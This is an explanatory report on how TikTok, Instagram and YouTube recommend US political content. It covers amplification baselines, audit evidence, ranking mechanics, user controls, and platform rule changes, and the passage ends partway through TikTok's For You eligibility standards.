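# How TikTok, Instagram and YouTube recommend contested US political content

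## Three platforms, and what it means to amplify or suppress a view

A large share of Americans use the video and photo platforms TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for entertainment and, increasingly, for news. Google owns YouTube, and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, owns Instagram. TikTok agreed in January 2026 to put its US business into a new venture with mostly non-Chinese backers, according to *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. All three platforms depend on a recommender, a system that selects posts or videos and orders them for each user. The recommender therefore strongly influences which posts about elections, candidates, abortion, immigration or gun control people see. People on the left and on the right have accused the platforms of biasing recommendations against their side.

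### Where the recommendations appear

A surface is one place in an app where recommendations appear. TikTok's main surface is the For You feed, an endless scroll of short videos. TikTok chooses these videos from those that have passed moderation and that its rules allow it to recommend. In the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that users spend more than 70% of their TikTok time in the For You feed.

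Instagram recommends posts in several parts of the app. *Instagram Ranking Explained*, by the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri (2023), describes a main Feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with suggested posts from other accounts. Explore is a grid of photos and videos from strangers, and Reels is a stream of short videos, also mostly from strangers. Each has its own ranking system, so a finding about Explore may not hold for Reels. The court found that Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels and only 7% on content from friends. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests option to open to Reels* that in October 2026 Instagram was working on an option to make the app open on Reels.

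The surfaces YouTube lists include the homepage, the Up Next suggestions beside the current video, and the Shorts player, a feed of short vertical videos much like TikTok's. Up Next differs a little from anything on the other two apps because its suggestions depend mainly on the video being played. A researcher can therefore follow a chain of suggestions from one video to the next and see where it leads.

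Otherwise the apps have become similar. James Boasberg, the judge in the antitrust case, wrote that they had come to have "nearly identical main features" (quoted in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). He also adopted Meta's distinction between "connected" content, which comes from accounts a user has friended or followed, and "unconnected" content, which comes from everyone else. Much of the argument about political suppression concerns unconnected content. A platform can keep a post visible to all its author's followers but still prevent it from reaching most of its potential audience through an eligibility rule, which determines whether the recommender may show the post to people who do not follow the author.

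### Who uses them

Pew Research Center asked 5,511 US adults between January 30 and June 18, 2026 which platforms they ever use. The news figures below come from Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), based on a survey of 5,166 adults in the last week of August. The party rows include independents who lean towards the party.

| | YouTube | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who use it | 84% | 51% | 37% |
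| Adults under 30 who use it | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| Adults 65 and over who use it | 65% | 21% | 11% |
| Republicans who use it | 84% | 47% | 33% |
| Democrats who use it | 86% | 56% | 42% |
| US adults who regularly get news there | 34% | 23% | 20% |
| The platform's users who regularly get news there | 41% | 46% | 53% |

TikTok has the smallest audience of the three platforms, but its users are the most likely to get news there. Only 3% of all adults got news on TikTok in 2020. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to get news on TikTok and Instagram, while the parties are about even on YouTube.

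Far fewer people post than watch. In a 2023 study of US adults on TikTok, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of users posted 98% of the publicly accessible videos, and that nearly half of users had never posted. The politics of what people upload can therefore differ a good deal from the politics of the audience, which affects any judgement about bias.

### Amplified compared with what?

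"Amplification" has at least three meanings in circulation. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, found that some people mean greater reach than a post would have had under a different design, some mean simply that a platform showed the post, and some mean that it showed users something they had not asked for. If amplification is merely showing, every post on a platform counts as amplified. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, compares this to a noticeboard outside a village shop, which gives every notice on it more readers than it would have had without the board. For a claim about political bias the comparative meaning is the useful one, and it requires a baseline: the exposure a view would have had under some stated alternative. In numbers,

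$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{share of recommendations the view receives}}{\text{share it would receive under the baseline}}$$

A ratio above 1 is amplification and a ratio below 1 is suppression. The platform may suppress a view by removing posts, making them ineligible for recommendation, or demoting them, which lowers their rank but leaves them up. Lazar describes four levels of exposure, from highest to lowest. A post may be a candidate for everyone's feed, for followers' feeds only, for some followers' feeds, or for no one's feed, so that only visitors to the author's profile find it.

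Most of the early measurement was done on Twitter, now X, because Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline when it introduced a ranked one in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) divided a tweet's reach among users with the ranked timeline by its reach in the chronological group. A newer audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), compared each user's ranked feed with the same user's chronological one. Political posts made up 38.0% of the chronological feed and about 43% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 14.2%, or a ratio of 1.14.

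The choice of baseline can determine whether a feed counts as amplifying or suppressing a view. Consider a hypothetical TikTok feed with 100 partisan videos, 44 of them Republican-aligned and 56 Democratic-aligned. If the standard is equal exposure for the two parties, the baseline is 50%. The Republican ratio is then 44/50, or 0.88, and the feed suppresses Republican content. Another standard is that a feed should mirror its audience. In Pew's survey, 33% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats use TikTok, so if the country has equal numbers of each, Republicans are 33/(33 + 42), or 44%, of the partisans on the app. With that baseline, the ratio is 44/44, or 1, and the feed is neutral. The baseline could also be uploads. If Republican-aligned videos were only 40% of the partisan videos that people post, the ratio would be 44/40, or 1.1, and the same feed would amplify them.

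None of these baselines is correct in general. A campaign may want equal time while a company wants to match users' tastes, so researchers have to state which goal they are testing. Sometimes the measure itself implies a baseline. Partisan skew, the Republican-aligned share of political recommendations minus the Democratic-aligned share, is −12 percentage points in the example. A skew of zero means equal shares, so anyone who reads a nonzero skew as bias is using the 50% baseline, perhaps without noticing.

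A baseline can also include the effects of earlier bias. If a recommender had driven Republicans off TikTok, the audience baseline would fall with them and the feed would still look fair. A chronological feed has the same weakness, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows by simulating 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, the simulated recommender gives an arbitrary group of them an unearned boost, and each viewer has a 5% chance of following any account that appears in the feed. After those rounds, the simulation starts comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts. When the boost in this later period is small, the ratio for the favoured group is below 1. Its members look suppressed because the followers they gained earlier already make them common in the chronological feed.

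Even without that history, chronological order is not impartial, since it gives more exposure to accounts that post often. Stray and colleagues point out that a chronological feed of every new upload on YouTube would be close to useless, so the comparison that worked on Twitter has no natural equivalent there.

Findings also depend on how researchers add up the results. Huszár and colleagues found no association between a politician's party and that politician's individual amplification, yet in the same data, amplification could still differ between whole parties, each counted as a group.

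A ratio alone does not identify the cause. If one party's supporters like and share more, a recommender that responds to likes will give that party more exposure even if it has no rule about politics. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, therefore define relative algorithmic amplification as the change in distribution between one algorithm and another "holding user behavior constant". They concede that this is hard to achieve because users and creators adapt when the ranking changes. In some experiments they adapted over three to six months, which a week-long test will miss.

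### What counts as a minority viewpoint

People who complain of suppression often describe their view as a minority one, which can mean several things.

A view may be rare, like support for a very small party, and equal exposure would be an odd standard for it. A recommender that matched videos to tastes would show such a view often to the few people who hold it and almost never to anyone else, so a tiny overall share is weak evidence of suppression. A better test is whether people who have shown an interest in the view still see videos expressing it.

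The view may also be common in the country but outnumbered in a particular place or audience. Republican opinions on TikTok are an example, according to Pew's figures, and so are progressive opinions among viewers of a conservative YouTube channel. In such cases, whether the view counts as amplified or suppressed depends on the choice between an equal-exposure baseline and an audience baseline, as in the example of the 44 videos. A separate question is who sees the view, since its supporters may see it often while the majority around them never does.

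"Minority" can also describe the people expressing a view rather than how many agree with it. A Black or Muslim creator's post about discrimination may express something most viewers accept, but an automated filter that misclassifies its vocabulary as hate speech would still reduce its reach. A count of Republican and Democratic videos could miss this, so researchers have to compare similar posts by creators from different groups to detect it. Some people want recommenders to go beyond parity and actively amplify traditionally marginalised voices, a position mentioned in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

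### The kinds of evidence

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. They often seed the accounts first by showing them chosen videos, so that the recommender infers an interest or a party leaning. Because the researchers control what each account does, they can compare the platform's responses to different behaviour fairly cleanly. They cannot learn this way how much of the material real people would watch. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) presents a model in which blindly following recommendations leads to niche content that actual users rarely choose. Audits also become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla (2025) had trouble reproducing earlier work and found that results often held only in the short term.

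Researchers can also use data from real users instead of artificial accounts. Volunteers share their viewing histories or let researchers log their browsing, which shows what they actually saw. But with this data it is much harder to tell whether the platform recommended a video or the person sought it out, and volunteers may differ from other users.

Randomised experiments are the best way to establish cause, because chance alone decides who gets which feed. Platforms can run them most easily, and the results apply only to the change tested. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a Facebook experiment in which showing users less like-minded content made no measurable difference to their attitudes. This result concerns persuasion and does not show whether Facebook's recommender amplified either side.

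Anyone can collect public view counts for thousands of real posts, across parties or before and after an event. But these counts combine views from the recommender with views from search, follows and links on other sites. A fall in views may mean that the platform demoted the posts or that people lost interest.

The companies hold the full records. Their reports are the best source for their written rules, the number of posts they removed and, sometimes, the results of internal tests. But the companies choose what to publish, outsiders can seldom check it, and removal counts don't show how many posts the companies demoted.

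Users' own reports are another source of evidence, and they include most allegations of a shadow ban, an undisclosed reduction in how many people see an account or a post. (Mosseri wrote that the term has no single shared definition.) A creator is often the first to notice that a video has stalled at zero views, and can document it the same day, but usually cannot tell a demotion from a technical fault or a dull video. A large number of such complaints is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that one side fares worse unless somebody has also counted the other side's stalled videos.

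## How the three recommenders choose and personalise videos

TikTok, Instagram and YouTube choose videos in broadly the same way. When a person opens a feed, the recommender gathers candidate videos, predicts how the person would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score, and then adjusts the order to add variety and apply the platform's rules. Any of these steps can change how much political content people see and which side benefits.

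### From candidates to a feed

No platform can score every video for every visitor, so methods that need less computation first pick out a small pool. A political video left out of the pool isn't recommended, even if it would have scored well. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods Instagram uses to find videos on a given interest. One matches words, another starts from videos the person has already engaged with, and a third compares numerical representations of the interest and of each video.

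The later steps appear in a paper from Meta about Instagram Reels, Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*. By the final ranking stage the pool holds a few hundred videos at most, and the recommender has to turn it into a list of about ten. A machine-learning model estimates the probability of several reactions to each video, such as liking it, sharing it, following its author or watching for more than ten seconds. The recommender then adds the estimates up:

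$$\text{score} = w_1\,p_{\text{like}} + w_2\,p_{\text{follow}} + w_3\,p_{\text{share}} + \cdots$$

Each *p* is a predicted probability, and each *w* is a weight reflecting how much the company values that reaction. Srinivas and colleagues give the form of the sum but not the weights.

The weights matter a good deal for politics. Suppose one clip calmly explains a Senate vote and another attacks the senators who cast it, and suppose finishing a video has a weight of 1 and liking it a weight of 2.

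| | Neutral clip | Hostile clip |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the viewer finishes it | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a share | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Score if a share has a weight of 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Score if a share has a weight of 6 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The neutral clip ranks first at the lower weight on shares, but the hostile clip overtakes it once the weight passes 3.5. An engineer might raise the weight for a non-political reason, for example because the company wants friends to send each other more videos. If one party's supporters post more hostile clips, that party would then gain exposure too, which is amplification when measured against the old weights.

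After scoring, the recommender adjusts the order. One kind of adjustment that Srinivas and colleagues describe lowers a video's score if another from the same category has just appeared. The penalty is largest when the two would be neighbours and shrinks exponentially with distance:

$$\text{penalty} = c \cdot e^{-(d-1)}$$

*d* is how many places back the earlier video is, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the previous video was political. With the higher weight on shares, the hostile clip drops from 0.92 to 0.77 and the neutral one from 0.82 to 0.67, so a cooking video with a score of 0.80 moves ahead of both. The hostile clip still ranks above the neutral one because the penalty applies to politics as a category. A variety rule like this limits how much politics appears in a row but doesn't change how political clips rank against each other. Other rules at this stage can remove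 a video from the list.

The older method scores each video on its own. Srinivas and colleagues tested a version that recalculates the predictions based on the videos already on the list. Over seven days, with 1.5% of users in each group, the new version raised time spent on Reels by 1.14% and reshares by 1.77%. They also compared the old and new lists for 13,197 requests. The longest run of videos on one topic became 4% to 5% shorter, and videos from creators the viewer already knew became 6.2% less common. They did not report politics separately, so it is unclear whether people who watch political Reels got more varied sources or only shorter runs of political videos.

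### Toxicity and engagement on TikTok

The example assumed people share the hostile clip three times as often as the neutral one, but real differences may be much smaller. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025) covers 51,680 political videos posted by 15,344 users from January 2024 to the November election. The researchers started with accounts that used election hashtags, looked up the videos those accounts had liked, and added the accounts that had posted those videos to the sample. A language model read the transcripts and labelled 20,385 videos Republican-leaning, 19,114 Democratic-leaning and 12,047 non-partisan. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the transcripts for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language.

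Toxic videos had 2.3% more interactions (likes, comments and shares combined) than comparable videos without toxic language (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 2.8%). The association was somewhat stronger for partisan than non-partisan videos. The estimate was a further 3.5% for toxic videos about immigration, but its confidence interval included zero.

Partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views of non-partisan ones. Republican-leaning videos had a median of 4,428 views, 1.6% more than the 4,359 for Democratic-leaning videos, but Democratic-leaning videos had more interactions (739 compared with 664).

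Biswas and colleagues measured engagement and did not observe what TikTok recommended. Their view counts include views from outside the For You feed. The 2.3% estimate holds the number of views constant, so it describes how people reacted to a video after seeing it and cannot show whether the recommender gave toxic videos more exposure.

The study does help indicate how strong the mechanism in the example might be. If toxicity raised the hostile clip's likes and shares by only 2.3%, its score at the lower weight would rise by about 0.008, which is too little to overtake the neutral clip. The effect on shares alone could still be larger than the total shows. A small advantage might also grow if early reactions bring a video more viewers, who then react too, but the study cannot test this.

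The sample grew through likes, so it probably over-represents videos that did well. Biswas and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective API can overrate the toxicity of African American English, so the toxicity label may partly reflect who is speaking.

### What each company has published

TikTok (2023) groups the signals that shape the For You feed into what a person does in the app, information about the video such as captions, sounds and hashtags, and device and account settings, which count for less. Finishing a longer video is a strong signal, while living in the same country as its creator is a weak one. TikTok first published this post in June 2020, and Tech Brew's *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System* (2020) called it the first inside look at the algorithm. An undated TikTok leaflet, *Control your scroll*, adds the topics a person has searched for and videos that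 people with similar interests enjoyed.

TikTok writes in the post that neither an account's follower count nor its past successes directly affect recommendations. If so, complaints of suppression need to allow for the fact that a political creator with a million followers has no guaranteed audience in the For You feed, even if TikTok hasn't demoted their videos. TikTok also deliberately includes some videos outside a person's known interests, so one unexpected partisan clip is weak evidence that TikTok is promoting its viewpoint. Users can ask why a particular video was recommended through a tool called "Why this video", though TikTok (2022) cautioned when introducing it that the explanations simplify the technical reasons.

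*Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues, is the best-known technical paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It describes a recommender that learns from users' actions almost as they happen and updates the live system within minutes, which helps to explain how a feed can change during a single sitting. But the paper is about computing infrastructure and does not list the For You feed's signals or weights. It also predates the change in TikTok's US ownership.

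According to Mosseri's 2023 explanation, Instagram ranks posts in the main Feed by how likely a person is to spend a few seconds on them, comment, like, share or tap on the author's profile picture. It ranks Reels mainly by how likely the person is to reshare the video, watch it to the end, like it or visit the page for its audio track. A political clip that people send to friends but seldom comment on could therefore do better on Reels than in the main Feed.

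YouTube's two best-known papers are dated, but they show how its goals changed. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one neural network that cut millions of videos to hundreds and a second that ranked those by expected watch time. The system used watch time instead of clicks because ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles and thumbnails. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. Engineers tuned the weight of each prediction by hand. The formula multiplied the predictions instead of adding them, so the sum given earlier only approximates YouTube's method.

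YouTube also surveys viewers. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that the company asks some people to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model then predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. This should help YouTube distinguish videos people were glad to have watched from those they watched in irritation. It may do less to limit hostile videos, since a committed partisan can give five stars to an attack on the other side.

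More recent papers describe a change in how YouTube represents videos. A semantic ID is a short code, computed from a video's content, that shares parts with the codes of similar videos. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial that uses YouTube's ranking model as one of its main examples, explains that these codes help recommenders handle new items, which have little viewing data. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports a live test in which YouTube's ranking model used the codes of the candidate video, the video now playing and the videos in the person's history. "Satisfied engagement" rose by 0.80% on the page where people watch videos and by 0.09% across the site. YouTube can therefore probably match a clip about a breaking political story to interested viewers before many people have watched it. The published results do not separate political videos from others.

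### How much the viewer chooses

The surfaces differ in how much a person decides before a video starts.

| Surface | What the person chooses |
|---|---|
| TikTok's For You feed, Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts | Whether to keep watching a video that is already playing |
| Instagram Explore, YouTube's homepage | Which picture or thumbnail to open |
| YouTube's Up Next | The first video, and then a suggestion, unless autoplay picks it |
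| Instagram's main Feed | Which accounts to follow, though the Feed adds suggested posts |

On the surfaces in the first row, a person can see a lot of politics without asking for it. The recommender also has to estimate interest largely from viewing time, which is ambiguous because people may watch a clip because they agree with it, because it annoys them or because they want to know what the other side is doing.

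Guo and colleagues showed 393 Instagram users the interests that the platform had inferred about them, and the users rated about 88.5% of the 7,261 entries accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected posts they had viewed without any personal interest in the subject. The study covered all subjects, so the error rate for politics could be higher or lower.

### How a feed changes as an account keeps watching

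Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, studied drift by running 68 sock-puppet accounts on TikTok's website through US servers. Each account had an interest in one contested subject: US politics, climate change, vaccines or the claim that the earth is flat. Most accounts also took a side. The political search phrases all concerned Donald Trump, so the two political sides were for and against Trump, which is narrower than right and left.

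In the seeding phase, each account searched for its subject and watched 25 matching videos. After a day's pause, it scrolled the For You feed for up to an hour a day, usually for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. In a check against human labels, the model identified political videos with 96.5% accuracy and their side with 94% accuracy.

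The first 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos, then 25 on their contested subject, and kept watching both kinds in their feeds. Their feeds became almost entirely cooking videos. Watching another 25 contested videos on the third day barely changed this, and even the political accounts saw little political content.

Another 32 accounts began with only a contested subject, although they also watched cooking videos whenever these appeared. The number of videos they saw on that subject varied widely. Over 15 days, the eight climate accounts together saw 6 climate videos, the vaccine accounts 126 vaccine videos, the flat-earth accounts 735 flat-earth videos and the eight political accounts 5,117 political videos. Politics quickly grew to 60–80% of the political accounts' feeds and mostly stayed there, while cooking made up about a quarter.

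Politics nearly disappeared from one set of feeds and made up most of another, and the main difference between them was 25 cooking videos at the start. The exact shares are uncertain because each group had only eight political accounts, but the contrast is large. This is a problem for any audit whose test accounts watch only politics, because they may see far more of it than a real person with several interests would.

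The climate result looks like suppression when compared with a feed that follows a person's interests. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone cannot explain the differences, because hashtags about vaccines and about US politics are similarly common on TikTok. One possible cause is a rule against misinformation that also catches accurate videos on the same subject. Half of the climate accounts sought videos that accept climate change, and their feeds had almost none either. The audit cannot show whether the cause was such a rule, a shortage of suitable videos, or a recommender that favoured cooking videos because they were more likely to hold viewers' attention.

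Accounts that had picked a side in US politics mostly saw political videos from that side. Trump supporters and opponents received similar numbers of videos from their own side and a few from the other. The recommendations did not drift towards either camp over time.

Four more accounts ran for nine days in January 2026 and watched both sides equally. Their feeds leaned heavily against Trump, moving from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where 1 means every political video supports Trump and −1 means every one opposes him. If the scale is the difference between the two sides divided by their total, as its end points suggest, the share of opposing videos rose from about 85% to 90%. An audit during the 2024 campaign had found a tilt in the other direction.

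The reported p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² overstates the certainty of the lean. A test of this type with four accounts as the unit of analysis could not produce a p-value below about 0.03, so the analysis must have used repeated readings of the same accounts, and those readings are not independent. Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States that month may have made critical videos more numerous or more popular. Without a count of what people were uploading, the lean could come from the supply of videos as easily as from the recommender.

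The evidence on YouTube Shorts is thinner and does not concern American politics. Pecher and colleagues summarise a 2025 audit by Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel that started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election. Recommendations moved quickly towards entertainment and other non-political subjects. This is closer to what happened to the climate and vaccine accounts on TikTok than to the political ones.

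A viewer's reactions can also change the tone of a feed within a topic. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learned by trial and error which likes and skips would bring more videos of a chosen kind. It got TikTok to recommend twice as much negative mental health content as a control account received. Nobody has published the same test with hostile and friendly political videos, though the method would suit it.

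### User controls and whether they work

The simplest control users have is to tell the platform that they don't want a video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok's phone app with cooking, fitness and sports betting in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others, so they could make accounts with the same history behave differently from then on.

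In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is about what a new account would see.

The main experiment had five runs for each topic. In each run, an account watched 25 videos on the topic, then scrolled through 200 in the For You feed and watched those that matched. Copies of the account then scrolled through another 200, either skipping videos on the topic or marking them "Not Interested". For the last 200, some copies started watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if these copies then saw significantly more of the topic than the copies that kept skipping or rejecting it.

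| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the feed in the first stage | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Topic's share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

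The button works, but a person has to find it behind a long press or in the share menu, keep using it and not go back to watching the unwanted videos later. Real users are less consistent than test accounts, and Kaplan and colleagues caution that their results do not contradict people who found the button useless.

Tapping "Not Interested" is more ambiguous for a political video than for a cooking video. Someone who taps it on a video attacking their own party may want less politics, less hostility or less of the other party. The study did not test how TikTok's recommender would treat that tap.

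TikTok's Manage Topics setting also lets users move a slider to see more or less of a whole topic. Current affairs is one of the topics, according to the news report *TikTok rolls out AI-powered Smart Keyword Filters*. TikTok says in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) that the sliders change how often a topic appears but cannot remove it.

Keyword filters are stricter and block videos that contain a chosen word. Since 2025 they can also catch synonyms. A filter on a candidate's name would hide both praise and criticism, so it suits a person who wants less politics better than one who wants a fairer mix. TikTok reports that people have filtered more than 200 million words, but this doesn't show how well the filters work. Users can also refresh the feed.

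Studies have produced different results on how well YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos work. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, Mozilla Foundation, 2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. It found that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested the buttons with sock-puppet accounts and found that repeated use of "Not interested" removed 88% of videos on the unwanted topic from the homepage.

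The sock puppets' persistence and differences in what each team counted as unwanted may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also found that the buttons had little effect on the suggestions beside a video, which fits Up Next's reliance on the current video. A person who clears a political topic from the homepage may see it again after opening one related video.

Of the three platforms, Instagram gives users the most control over the interests its recommender infers about them. Its Your Algorithm feature lists those interests and lets users type in topics they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature started on Reels in December 2025, reached Explore in April 2026 and covered the main Feed by June. Meta's *User Control* also lists "Not interested", hidden words, a 30-day pause on suggested posts,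 a chronological feed of followed accounts and a separate control for political content.

Meta's own tests suggest that asking for a topic works well. Guo and colleagues report that the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of newly added interests. A separate model classified 87.2% of a sample of the resulting recommendations as on topic. The researchers also randomly assigned users to versions with parts of the system switched off. Removing all special treatment of added interests cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Of that drop, 13.7 points came from no longer gathering extra candidates on the topic, 11.1 from removing reserved places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from removing higher scores for matching videos.

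Users liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each and skipped them slightly more often. A recommender that gives heavy weight to viewing time would therefore tend to drift back towards what people watch rather than what they say they want. Similarly, someone who asks for calm policy explainers but lingers on angry clips could still be shown the angry clips.

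The effect of removing a topic is harder to assess. Instagram already filtered out unwanted interests, and Guo and colleagues tested an addition that also demotes similar posts. Compared with the filter alone, it reduced the reappearance of unwanted topics by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so it is unclear from them how often an unwanted topic still came back. The results also combine all topics, so it is unclear whether removing "election news" works as well as removing "reality TV". Instagram also checks typed interests against its sensitivity and integrity rules, and shows an error message when it rejects one. If those rules treated some political causes as more sensitive than others, supporters of those causes would have less control over their feeds. Nobody outside Meta has tested which political terms Instagram accepts.

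## Platform rules on political recommendations, and what the platforms disclose

A recommender can rank only the videos that a platform's rules allow. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all publish these rules, and have changed them in different directions since 2023. Instagram restricted political recommendations in 2024 and lifted most of the restriction in 2025. YouTube gradually relaxed its rules on election claims, while TikTok began keeping more kinds of election claims out of the For You feed. The companies disclose far less about how they apply the rules, and their regular reports do not compare the two parties.

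### Instagram's political content limit

On February 9, 2024, Instagram announced that it would not "proactively recommend content about politics" from accounts a person does not follow. FOX 5 DC's *Instagram stopped recommending political content* reproduces much of the announcement. The limit applied to public accounts in parts of the app including Explore, Reels, the suggested posts in the main Feed, and Suggested Users, a list of accounts a person might want to follow. Followers could still see an account's political posts in Feed and Stories. NPR's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see* (2024) reports that Meta had already spent several years reducing political content on Facebook because, Meta said, users wanted less of it.

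Instagram stopped showing political accounts' posts to people who didn't follow them. Because the policy also covered Suggested Users, Instagram could also stop suggesting the accounts themselves, which would slow their growth. Newcomers had the most to lose because a first-time candidate with 3,000 followers had lost the app's main route to everyone else, while a senator could still reach two million followers.

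The Markup's *Instagram Creators* (2024) found three versions of Instagram's definition of political content. The announcement covered posts "potentially related to things like laws, elections, or social topics", and a help page added governments. The settings screen had the fullest version, which included social topics that affect "a group of people and/or society at large". Read literally, that covers a video about wheelchair access or school meals. An automated system had to decide which posts counted as political. If it classified posts about one group's daily life as political more often than posts about another's, the limit would have suppressed some views more than others, even though it did not mention party.

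Instagram turned the limit on for everyone, so users who wanted political recommendations had to find the setting and choose "Don't limit". FOX 5 DC noted that the announcement mentioned a control but did not explicitly say that the limit would be the default, and 1News' *Instagram is limiting suggested political content* (2024) reported that Instagram did not directly notify users. Many learned of the limit in March, when other users began posting tutorials on switching it off. Users who had never heard of the setting did not choose to keep the limit, so the number who left it on is poor evidence of how many wanted it.

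Creators could get some notice through Instagram's Account Status page. Instagram had extended it in December 2022 to show professional accounts whether their posts were eligible for recommendation. In April 2023 the page also began to show whether Instagram could recommend the account itself, as Instagram's *Helping You Understand What's Going On with Your Account* explains. A creator with an ineligible post could edit it or ask for another review. People with personal accounts could not check their posts' eligibility.

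The Markup checked its own account on March 25, 2024 and found that Instagram had flagged none of its recent posts as political. It asked readers to send screenshots of flagged posts to work out what Instagram's definition of political content meant in practice. One newsroom's result is weak evidence of how the rule works, partly because Instagram warns that eligibility does not guarantee recommendation. A creator's posts may still rank poorly when the status page shows no problem, and the page does not give the reason.

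### The reversal in January 2025

Mosseri announced in January 2025 that Instagram would recommend political content again. Users could choose between less, standard and more, with standard as the default, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. The change began in the United States that week. Mosseri said it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around political content. Instagram still has to decide which posts are political to offer this setting, but mistakes do less damage under the new default because a post labeled political can still be recommended to people who don't follow the account.

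Engadget described the reversal as one of several moves that seemed designed to please President-elect Donald Trump. The timing fits that reading but does not establish the motive. Users had also been complaining about the limit for most of a year.

In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated on September 18, 2025, Meta wrote that it would treat politics "more like other types of content" and might recommend it from accounts people do not follow. "More like" allows for some special treatment, which Meta does not describe. Meta gives Reels, Explore and suggested posts in the Feed as examples of where Instagram might recommend political content. It does not mention Suggested Users, which the 2024 limit covered, so it is unclear whether Instagram again suggests political accounts as freely as other accounts.

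The user control has also become less clear. In March 2026, Meta described it as letting people decide "whether or not" Instagram recommends political content, with no mention of three levels. By then, Meta's definition of political content covered governments, elections and topics touching on "certain social issues". Meta has not published a list of those issues or the amount of political content a person receives at each level.

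Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* records that Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme at the same time. Ending the programme meant that Instagram would no longer reduce the distribution of posts because its fact-checkers had rated them false. The programme's replacement, Community Notes, lets users attach context to a post. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in April 2025 that the notes would carry no penalties.

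*To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the ranking changes were the least clear part of the package and probably the most important. It considers fact-checking too small to matter much, since one estimate found only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. That number somewhat understates the programme's reach, because Meta could apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. The point about ranking is still a good one, because outsiders could see that the fact-checkers had gone but not how much weight the recommender now gave to politics.

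### TikTok's For You eligibility standards

TikTok has no general limit on recommending politics. It judges individual videos and may remove them, leave them up but keep them out of the For You feed, or let its system recommend them. The fullest description of these rules is in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the new US joint venture filed with California's attorney general on April 1, 2026. The filing includes the Community Guidelines that TikTok released in August 2025.

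The main test for misinformation is how much harm it could do. TikTok removes false content that could cause significant harm, such as serious injury or the undermining of fundamental social institutions. It leaves up content that could cause moderate harm but makes it ineligible for the For You feed. Several kinds of ineligible video are common in political argument:

- conspiracy theories that blame a powerful group, such as "the government", and are likely to undermine public confidence
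- genuine footage with a misleading description, such as a concert crowd presented as a protest
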